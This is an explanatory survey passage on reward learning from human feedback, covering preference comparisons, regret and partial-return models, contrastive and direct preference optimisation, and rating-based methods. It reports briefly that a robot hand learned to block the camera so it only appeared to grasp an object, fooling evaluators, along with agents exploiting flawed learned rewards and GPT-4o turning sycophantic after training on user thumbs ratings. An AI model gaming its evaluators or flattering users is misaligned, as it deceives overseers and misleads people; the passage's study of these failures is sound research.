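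Continued labelling helps only if the evaluators can see what is wrong. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be grasping the object, but the evaluators approved. Further comparisons of the original videos would only have reinforced this behaviour. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

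People can also mislead the agent by trying to help. Rewarding progress towards overtaking worked well in Enduro. But in some other games, Ibarz and colleagues found what they call "reward pits", in which the agent got stuck repeating the approved movements because people had preferred clips where it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These pits resemble the circuits that ordinary praise can produce, and they are one reason why training on human answers worked less well than training on the program's in Breakout and Pong.

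Comparisons also help little if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, random exploration almost never reaches a reward, and preferences alone led to no progress. Ibarz and colleagues overcame this by first training the agent to imitate human demonstrations. Across all nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

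### Comparing answers from language models

The same method later became a standard way to train chatbots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team used the rankings for about 33,000 requests to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. This model gives one score to a whole answer instead of summing over steps. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, which limits reward hacking. The contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. They preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

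By 2026, comparisons had become one part of a longer process. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026 edition) describes them as a way to teach style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning is used for tasks whose answers a program can check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes training that combines both signals. The judge is now often a model too. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a language model compares pairs of answers when there is no way to verify them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses requests from a well-known set of human comparisons, but trains with an existing reward model instead of the human choices. It also cautions that Bradley-Terry scores are noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better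 answer.

### When two behaviours differ in several ways

A single choice between two behaviours can be ambiguous. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put toast on a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two people may reasonably disagree about which attempt is better, and the same person may answer differently the next day. Whatever the answer, the reward model gets no information about whether the reason was hygiene or the dropped toast.

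More answers do not necessarily solve this. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) cites a study in which reward models picked up on irrelevant features even after thousands of comparisons. Its method lets people add a reason for their preference. If someone writes that a robot in a corridor kept further away from people, a language model identifies the feature (distance to people), whether the comment is positive, and whether the value was high or low. The system then finds the part of the preferred clip where the distance was greatest and trains the reward model to give that part more reward. However, a designer has to list the features in advance and supply a way to measure each one.

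Torne and colleagues let people choose the criteria themselves. Their method, *freeform preference learning*, works as follows:

1. A person watches two complete attempts side by side, names the criteria that matter, such as "hygiene" or "speed", and says which attempt is better on each. The system drops ties.
2. A reward model receives the images from an attempt together with the name of a criterion and returns a score. It learns from the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to each criterion separately.
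3. The system scores all stored attempts on a set of main criteria and rescales the scores, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
4. The policy learns to imitate the stored actions, with the task and the scores of that attempt as part of its instructions. One instruction might read "put the toast in the plate, speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1".
5. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores. The robot makes new attempts, people compare them, and the process repeats.

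In the toast example, the pair above now has two clear answers, one about hygiene and one about dropping. Because the criteria are in ordinary language, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing. The policy also learns from bad attempts, because the scores show what was bad about them. Imitation replaces the reinforcement learning that Christiano and colleagues used, which needs far more attempts than a real robot can make.

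Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per method and task. They compared it with policies that learned from one overall preference per pair, in one case from the same number of pairs and in the other from three to six times as many. A further comparison, filtered cloning, imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. The success rates were:

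| Method | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform preferences | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Filtered cloning | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall preferences, same number of pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preferences, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The average lead over the next best method is 38 percentage points. This includes the last task, in which the robot must put a cube into whichever of three bowls the user names. A policy with only one overall score receives no information about which bowl that is, so the task tests whether the user can steer the robot more than whether the feedback was good. Without this task, the averages are 0.73 for freeform preferences and 0.40 for filtered cloning, which is still a large difference.

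The toast task gives the best evidence that the criteria themselves matter. In the freeform method, people compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 answers, using 41 different names for criteria that fell into six topics. The policy with more overall preferences learned from about as many answers, one for each of 1,492 pairs, but succeeded in only 10% of attempts. Its pairs also took longer to label, because people using the freeform method gave about five answers per viewing of a pair and so were about 1.85 times as fast per answer.

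In simulation, the advantage was less clear. One task was to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order. Policies trained with freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time and those trained with overall preferences 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues kept the separate criteria but trained the policy on their average, without scores in its instructions, the success rate fell to 18%. In that task, putting scores in the instructions seems to have mattered much more than splitting the preference into several criteria.

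Separate criteria did help when the user wanted a combination missing from the demonstrations. In another simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot placing a nut on a left peg both quickly and slowly, but on a right peg only slowly. The freeform policy learned to place it on the right peg quickly, taking about a third less time than the policies trained on overall preferences. It could also switch to the left peg on request.

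People's criteria changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened, and later looked at wrinkles and alignment. This change shows up here as new criteria, but it would be hidden if people gave only a single overall preference, as it is in the ratings that Ji and Chen studied. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects similarly detailed feedback for language models. People choose between two responses, mark whether each one leaks private information or leaves out something the task needs, and explain their choice.

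With freeform preferences, whoever sets the scores in the robot's instructions decides how much hygiene is worth compared with speed, rather than the person who compares the attempts. Torne and colleagues list the choice of scores as an open problem. If the robot has never been both very fast and very careful, asking for both may not produce either. The policy also works with a fixed set of criteria, so adding a criterion requires another round of training.

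## Whether a comparison reveals reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed instead that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, which also depends on where the agent started and ended up.

### Two models of the same choice

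Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal, it receives a reward of −1 for each step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Nearly everyone would prefer the first segment, but the total reward is −2 in both.

The *partial-return model* scores a segment only by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two partial returns into the probability that one segment is preferred to the other. Since both partial returns are −2, the model predicts that the two segments are equally likely to be preferred.

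The *regret model* keeps the formula but compares regrets. Let V* and Q* be the values of states and actions under the best policy. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), and the regret of a segment is the total over its steps:

P(segment 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

V* is −5 at five steps from the goal. A step towards the goal gives a reward of −1 and leaves four more steps, so Q* is also −5 and the regret is 0. A step away gives a reward of −1 and leaves six more steps, so Q* is −7 and the regret is 2. The two segments therefore have regrets of 0 and 4, and the model predicts that people prefer the segment that approaches the goal with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.98.

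When nothing is left to chance, the sum simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the better decision, even if it led to a worse outcome. For example, it predicts that they will prefer not buying a lottery ticket to buying one that wins, whereas the partial-return model predicts the opposite.

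Regret is the negative of advantage, so the regret model resembles COACH, which treats praise and criticism as measures of advantage. But COACH defines advantage relative to the agent's current policy, while the regret model uses the best policy. The regret model therefore assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which they are less likely to do in an unfamiliar task.

### The delivery study

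Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who judged a delivery van's behaviour on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, and either one ended the attempt. Each step gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. A coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

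Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). The partial-return model cannot explain this tendency. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

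The regret model therefore fits better, but losses of 0.62 and 0.57 correspond to typical probabilities of only about 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Some of this loss is unavoidable because people could answer that two segments were equally good, and no model can do better on those answers than predicting 50% for each segment.

The researchers then hid the rewards, learned reward functions from the comparisons and computed the best policy for each one. With sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were nearly always slightly better.

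The study favoured the partial-return model in one respect. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it, because without them its policies did worse than random driving. But the task was small and deterministic, with a reward made up of six features. Calculating regret also requires the best policy for every candidate reward, the same requirement that makes inverse reinforcement learning slow. They approximated regret by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating V* from the ones that did best under the candidate reward.

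### What unlimited comparisons could settle

Knox and colleagues also asked what the answers could reveal if people compared every possible pair of segments infinitely often. They prove that if people follow the regret model, the answers determine which policies are optimal:

1. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is a best action, so these segments rank above all others.
2. Any reward function that reproduces the answers must put the same segments at the top.
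3. It therefore makes the same actions best in every state, and so has the same optimal policies.

The recovered reward may still differ from the person's reward in ways that don't affect the best policy. The proof holds even if people make mistakes, provided they choose the segment with less regret more than half the time. It also assumes that the learner can consider every reward function, calculate regret exactly and find the best fit.

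If people follow the partial-return model, even unlimited answers can leave the best policy unknown. In the earlier example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes it from −1 to +1. Both segments now collect +2, so the model still predicts an even choice, but the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Under the regret model, the same addition would change the predicted answers.

Comparisons can also fail to reveal the reward when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win w or lose 10, and a safe option pays 0. Someone who always prefers the outcome with the higher partial return will prefer winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, for any positive w. Their answers are therefore the same whether w is above or below 10, even though the gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10. Occasional mistakes would help, because people make more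 of them when two outcomes are close in value, so the error rate would give evidence about the size of w.

A third problem is that single-step segments contain no later rewards, so under partial return, comparing them gives no information about the discount factor.

### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

Most reward models are trained on the assumption that people's preferences follow partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the partial-return and regret models both give each step a number and compare the totals. Training finds the numbers that best fit people's answers. If the answers actually follow regret, these numbers are the advantages of actions under the best policy, but the system uses them as rewards.

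In the example, a step towards the goal would get 0 and a step away −2, although the true reward is −1 for both. If the advantages are exact, this doesn't change the optimal policy. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 and all worse actions have negative advantages, so an agent can collect at most 0, and it does so only if it always takes a best action.

The mistake can even help, because the agent finds out immediately that a step away is bad. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from these mistaken rewards than from the true ones. Knox and colleagues suggest this is why the usual method works so well despite a poor model of how people choose.

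The harm comes from errors in the learned advantages, including the constant that cannot be detected from comparisons. Suppose this constant adds 1.5 to every step, so that a step towards the goal has a reward of 1.5 and a step away has a reward of −0.5. Stepping away and back then earns a total of 1, and without discounting the agent repeats this for ever instead of finishing. This is the positive circuits problem, caused here by errors in the learned advantages rather than by a trainer who praises too much.

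If the model has instead subtracted 1, every loop loses reward, so the agent correctly heads for the goal. But in a task where the agent should keep going, such as balancing a pole, the same error would teach it to end the attempt as soon as possible.

Knox and colleagues compared this use of the learned numbers with taking the action that has the highest number, as TAMER does with predicted feedback. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. In 73 of those 75, they could predict which method would do better from whether the best loop gained or lost reward and whether the optimal policy ended the attempt.

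Giving all attempts the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the problem. Another remedy is to extend the compared attempts with steps after their end, each worth zero. This brought the highest number in each state closer to zero but did not remove the bias completely. Taking the action with the highest number is simpler, since adding the same constant to every action's number doesn't change which one is highest. But then, as with TAMER, the agent cannot plan a detour if somebody blocks the usual path.

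### Contrastive preference learning

If comparisons reveal advantages, a learner can skip the reward function and fit a policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. If α is the weight of this bonus, the best policy satisfies

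A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s),

where A* is the advantage under that policy. The more often the best policy takes an action, the higher the action's advantage. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) substitutes this into the regret model. The score of a segment becomes

S = Σ γᵗ α ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

and the loss for a comparison is

loss = −ln [exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻))],

where + marks the preferred segment and − the other one.

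For example, two segments might have two steps each, with α = 1 and no discounting. If the policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other segment's actions 0.5 and 0.2, the exponentials of the scores are the products of these probabilities, 0.25 and 0.10. The predicted probability of the preference is 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred segment's actions more likely relative to the other's.

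This is ordinary supervised learning on stored data. It also removes the unknown constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1. But with few comparisons, many policies fit equally well, and some favour actions that are not in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply S⁻ by a number λ between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

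Experiments on six Meta-World tasks trained CPL on attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time. A program compared segments of these attempts by their regret. The main competing method fitted a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning on the stored data. When the policy received object positions and each segment appeared in few comparisons, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policy received camera images instead, again with few comparisons per segment, CPL did about as well as the main competing method on most tasks, but it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

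These labels followed the model that CPL assumes. In four further tests, Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, and added answers predicted by a model. CPL beat the competitor in three tests but scored 48 to the competitor's 72 in the other. The researchers suggest that the person who labelled the data for that test followed planned rules rather than regret.

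Later results on Meta-World were less favourable to CPL. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on four data sets for each of six tasks, and CPL had the lower success rate in 23 of the 24 cases. Their program's labels may have been noisier than those of Hejna and colleagues, so CPL may need cleaner labels than the original tests suggested.

Cho and colleagues also object to CPL's definition of regret. CPL scores each action as if the best policy took over afterwards, even if a worse policy produced the segment. Cho and colleagues instead record which policy produced each segment and measure regret as V*(s) − Q(s, a), where Q assumes that this policy continues. Their method beat CPL in 22 of the 24 cases and the reward-based method in 14. A program supplied the labels in these tests too, so the results show which algorithm uses such labels better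 but don't show how people judge.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) extends CPL to policies that must also be safe, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses it to learn from crowd preferences. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) applies a variant to modern robot policies, using automatically generated preferences. In a simulated task of putting two groceries in a basket, the variant raised success from 18% to 65%, compared with 37% for imitating filtered attempts. In another task, placing two mugs on plates, filtered imitation did slightly better than the variant.

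### Direct preference optimisation

For language models, a segment is usually a single step, in which the state is a request and the action is the whole answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons of answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. The usual training maximises a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to request x, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from a reference model. The best policy for this objective is

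π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

Both answers respond to the same request, so the term with Z(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. If D is the remaining difference, preferred answer minus rejected answer, the loss is

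loss = ln(1 + exp(−D)).

Suppose β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Then D = 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, and the predicted probability of the preference has risen only from 50% to 53%. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model.

Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation is a special case of contrastive preference learning (CPL) where both segments start in the same state and last one step. For such segments, partial return and regret lead to the same calculations, so the success of chatbots trained this way is not evidence for one model over the other.

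The reward and regret interpretations differ in a conversation with several turns. Choosing the answer with the highest learned score ignores later turns if the score is a reward, but accounts for them if it is an advantage. A clarifying question, for example, may have little value in itself but still be the best reply. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts explicitly from regret and derives a training rule similar to direct preference optimisation.

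### What people expect the agent to do next

The regret model assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after the segment ends. This assumption could be dangerous if the agent is imperfect. A road along a cliff may be the quickest route for an excellent driver, but a poor driver should take the longer road inland.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether beliefs about an agent's ability affect preferences. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, and others watched one of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, and neither group differed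 significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

Dandekar and colleagues propose replacing the best policy in the regret model with the policy that the person expects the agent to have. They trained agents with CPL on computer-generated preferences in a grid with a cliff. For an agent that acted at random half the time, preferences generated to account for this gave an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for preferences generated by assuming perfect behaviour. When the agent acted at random only 10% of the time, assuming perfect behaviour gave the higher return, 3.1 against 1.5, so accurate beliefs about the agent do not always produce the best policy.

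Other models also relax the assumption of perfect behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) assume that people judge a segment by its reward plus their own estimate of the final state's value. They show that an agent can infer the person's goals even if these estimates are wrong. In the example with the goal five steps away, this model also predicts a probability of 0.98 if the person expects the agent to go straight to the goal afterwards, so the example cannot distinguish this model from the regret model. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that people understand what tends to happen under the policy they are evaluating.

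### Steering people towards one model

Instead of looking for a model that fits people better, researchers can try to make people's answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery task, comparing each group with a control group:

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return | Moved answers towards regret |
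|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant effect |

Displaying the numbers is not practical, because it requires knowing the reward that the system is supposed to learn. Training is practical but tiring, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think fatigue explains why training people to judge by regret did not carry over to a new game. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return. This result is further evidence for the regret model.

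Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return. Christiano and colleagues gave a similar instruction, to choose the clip in which better things happen, so their contractors may have followed partial return more closely than people usually do. But wording can have unexpected effects. In a version of the task with random teleportation, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider outcomes, including luck, but it moved them significantly towards regret.

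Most of these changes also led to better learned rewards. The exception was teaching people to calculate partial return in the game they then judged. Their answers followed the model more closely, but the learned rewards were worse. The researchers think this is because even answers that follow partial return perfectly leave the reward ambiguous.

Comparing whole attempts can remove the disagreement between partial return and regret. If two attempts start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, they have the same starting value and no reward left to collect, so both measures predict the same choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated preferences over whole attempts partly for this reason. However, comparing whole attempts makes it harder to work out which moments made one better.

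## Ratings of whole attempts, from robots to chatbots

A comparison shows which of two attempts is better, but not whether either is good. If a robot arm drops a brick in one attempt and never reaches it in another, a person comparing them can prefer the first but cannot indicate that both failed. Someone who rates each attempt separately, for instance as bad, neutral or good, can mark both as bad. TAMER's trainers judged single actions, whereas the ratings in this section each cover a whole attempt or clip.

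### Ratings as numbers and as bands

The simplest approach treats a rating as a quantity to predict. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescale ratings of chatbot answers from 1–7 to 0–1 and fit a reward model by regression, with the loss

loss = (σ(f) − a)²,

where a is the rescaled rating, f is the model's score and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. A rating of 5 becomes 0.67, so a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.03. This assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal differences in quality. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, point out that the step from 5 to 7 may not mean the same to a person as the step from 3 to 5.

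*Rating-based reinforcement learning*, which White, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, avoids this assumption by treating ratings as bands:

1. Add up the predicted rewards over each rated clip, and rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result R.
2. Sort the clips by R and set the boundaries B so that each band holds as many clips as the person put in it. If the person called four clips out of ten bad, the first boundary lies halfway between the fourth and fifth.
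3. Give each band a probability proportional to exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)), where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are its lower and upper boundaries and k reflects how noisy the ratings are.
4. Adjust the reward model to make the person's actual ratings as probable as possible.

Suppose the boundaries between bad, neutral and good are 0.4 and 0.7, k is 30, and a clip has R = 0.85. The model then gives "good" a probability of 94%, "neutral" 6% and "bad" almost zero. The loss is 0.07 if the person rated the clip "good", 2.8 if they rated it "neutral" and 12.2 if they rated it "bad".

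Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, argue that such a loss ignores the order of the ratings, so that a 3 is no closer to a 4 than to a 1. This is not quite right, since in the example the loss for "bad" is more than four times the loss for "neutral". Their method adds a regression term and learns how much weight to give it. It outperformed the original method on six simulated tasks, but a program supplied all the ratings.

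Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, raise a more serious objection. Two attempts rated "good" need not be equally good, but the loss for every attempt in a band is lowest at the same value of R. They describe this value as the middle of the band, although under the formula it is 1 for the top band and 0 for the bottom band. Either way, the person's true reward function can have a higher loss than a wrong one.

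### Learning from the order alone

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. With n rating classes, numbered from 0 to n − 1, it works like this:

1. Draw one attempt at random from each class.
2. Add up the predicted rewards over each attempt, with discounting, to get its predicted return.
3. Rank the attempts by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest.
4. Compute the *ranking mean squared error*, which is the average of (rank − rating)² over the n attempts.
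5. Adjust the reward model to lower this error, and repeat with new attempts.

For example, a person might have rated three attempts at stacking a brick:

| Attempt | Rating | Predicted return | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the brick, then drops it | 1 (neutral) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stacks the brick | 2 (good) | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Never reaches the brick | 0 (bad) | 3.2 | 1 | 1 |

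The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. It drops to zero once the attempt that lifts the brick has a higher predicted return than the one that never reaches it, however small the gap.

Exact ranks are whole numbers, so a small change in the rewards usually doesn't change them, and training has no gradient to follow. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly. In Kharyal and colleagues' illustration, returns of 1.0, 4.5 and 3.2 get soft ranks of 0.7, 2.5 and 1.5, which would make the loss 0.86.

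They prove that if the ratings contain no errors and the model can express the person's reward, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank every attempt in a higher class above every attempt in a lower one. With three classes, the proof holds if each soft rank is off by no more than about 0.45, which requires less smoothing than in the illustration. If people make mistakes, the loss fits the average rating an attempt would get, so the order is still right as long as better attempts get higher ratings on average.

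R4 lacks the advantage that ratings were supposed to have over comparisons, because the loss would be the same if the person had called the three attempts terrible, bad and mediocre. The remaining advantage is efficiency, since a hundred ratings spread evenly over four classes order 3,750 pairs of attempts, whereas a hundred comparisons order a hundred pairs directly.

### Tests with simulated ratings

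In Kharyal and colleagues' main simulated experiment, a program gave feedback while agents learned six movement tasks. They compared R4 with rating-based reinforcement learning and with PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, three methods that learn from pairs of clips. Every method received the same number of answers, so a person in the program's place would have had to watch twice as many clips for the preference methods. The table shows the final return on the benchmark's own reward, averaged over five runs:

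| Task | R4 | Rating-based RL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 beat all three preference methods on every task, though its lead over QPA in Walker-walk was small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 173 and 199). Kharyal and colleagues also report that R4 learned significantly faster than every competing method in three tasks, but the p-values for the area under the learning curve meet their own significance threshold only in Humanoid-stand.

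The same number of ratings and comparisons can carry different amounts of information. In Walker-walk, the program initially sorted clips into 16 bands by their true reward. An error-free choice among 16 bands can carry up to four bits, while a comparison carries one. No person could sort clips of a walking robot that precisely. R4 also had its own schedule for asking questions and its own way of choosing clips, though the rival methods did no better when they used these too.

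A further test added errors to the ratings by moving some of them up or down one class. On a pendulum task, R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings shifted as rating-based reinforcement learning did with 10% shifted.

### Tests with human ratings

Eight people took part in Kharyal and colleagues' human study, at least seven of them with expertise in computing. They rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target (Reacher) or a one-legged robot hopping (Hopper), and chose their own number of classes, from 4 to 12. With 100 ratings per person, R4 led to better policies than rating-based reinforcement learning on both tasks:

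| Task | People | R4 | Rating-based RL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 did only slightly worse in Reacher with these ratings than with simulated ones. But the instructions had told participants which behaviours to rank higher, so their ratings probably agreed with the benchmark more than they otherwise would have. Letting participants use up to 12 classes may also have hurt the older method. When White or a colleague rated clips for that method, it worked better with three to seven classes than with two or eight.

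The human study did not include a preference method, so R4's lead over those methods was shown only with simulated feedback. White and colleagues had twenty people each spend 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as good or bad, and another 30 minutes choosing between pairs of them. Participants gave 14.0 ratings per minute, compared with 8.7 preferences. Training on the ratings worked about as well as training on the preferences for a simulated cheetah, and at least as well for a simulated swimmer. Participants found rating less demanding, but liked the two methods equally.

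The experiment had seven people per task, so it is modest evidence that ratings are at least as good as preferences when people spend the same amount of time giving them. It also used only two rating classes, so it doesn't show that people can use a longer scale well.

### How consistent people's ratings are

Yu and colleagues tested longer rating scales with 90 crowdworkers, who watched 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, and then the same 100 again without being told they were repeats. Half answered "good" or "bad" and half gave a number from 0 to 10. Each clip showed a single action, so the results may not fully apply to whole attempts.

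| Second answer compared with the first | Share of clips |
|---|---|
| Good or bad: same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10: same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10: within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10: within two points | 77.7% |

Even with the two-point allowance, random ratings from 0 to 10 would match less often than random good-or-bad labels, about 40% of the time compared with 50%. People's standards also shifted during the session. The second round of answers differed significantly from the first for 27 of the 45 people who used numbers and 15 of the 45 who used two labels.

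Differences between people were larger still. The average person's scores on the 0–10 scale differed significantly from those of 84% of the other raters, compared with 58% on the good-or-bad scale. Flawed behaviour seems particularly hard to score. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), people's scores for a failed attempt had a standard deviation of 28.3, compared with 15.6 for their estimates of how far the robot had got. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), scores also depend on the order in which people see the examples. One remedy, used in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), is to show people earlier attempts and their scores next to the new one, so that they score partly by comparison.

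A noisy scale can carry more information than a thumb up or down. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, measured this for films by calculating how much a person's first rating reveals about their second rating of the same film. It revealed 0.42 bits with two options, 0.83 with six and 0.81 with ten, so the benefit seems to level off by about six. Ten-point ratings take longer to give, but they carried more information per second (0.19 bits against 0.11). The per-second figures are rough estimates that combine two studies.

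Yu and colleagues' robot experiment also suggests that 0–10 scores carry more information than good-or-bad ratings, but the learner had to allow for how each person used the scale. TAMER agents trained on the raw scores, with 5 subtracted, did no better than those trained on good-or-bad ratings. Yu and colleagues then sorted each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and weighted each score by its position within its group. This raised the average return to 4.2 points above that of the good-or-bad agents, on a scale from −50 to 14.

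Studies of chatbot answers differ on how well ratings match direct choices. Bansal and colleagues found that the two conflicted in 58% of 500 human comparisons, though this includes every case where only one of them gave a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of people's preferences and the difference in their ratings. This close match is less surprising because annotators rated both answers just before choosing between them, and the researchers discarded outlying judgements. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, a difference the five-point scale did not capture.

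Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of feedback for the same answers. On a test of picking the better of two answers, a regression model trained on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7%. With careful annotators, the choice between ratings and preferences mattered little. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences scored higher, at 93.7%.

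### Thumbs up and down in GPT-4o

Unlike paid annotators, chatbot users don't follow instructions about what counts as a good answer, so their thumbs up and down may simply show whether they liked a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model became sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

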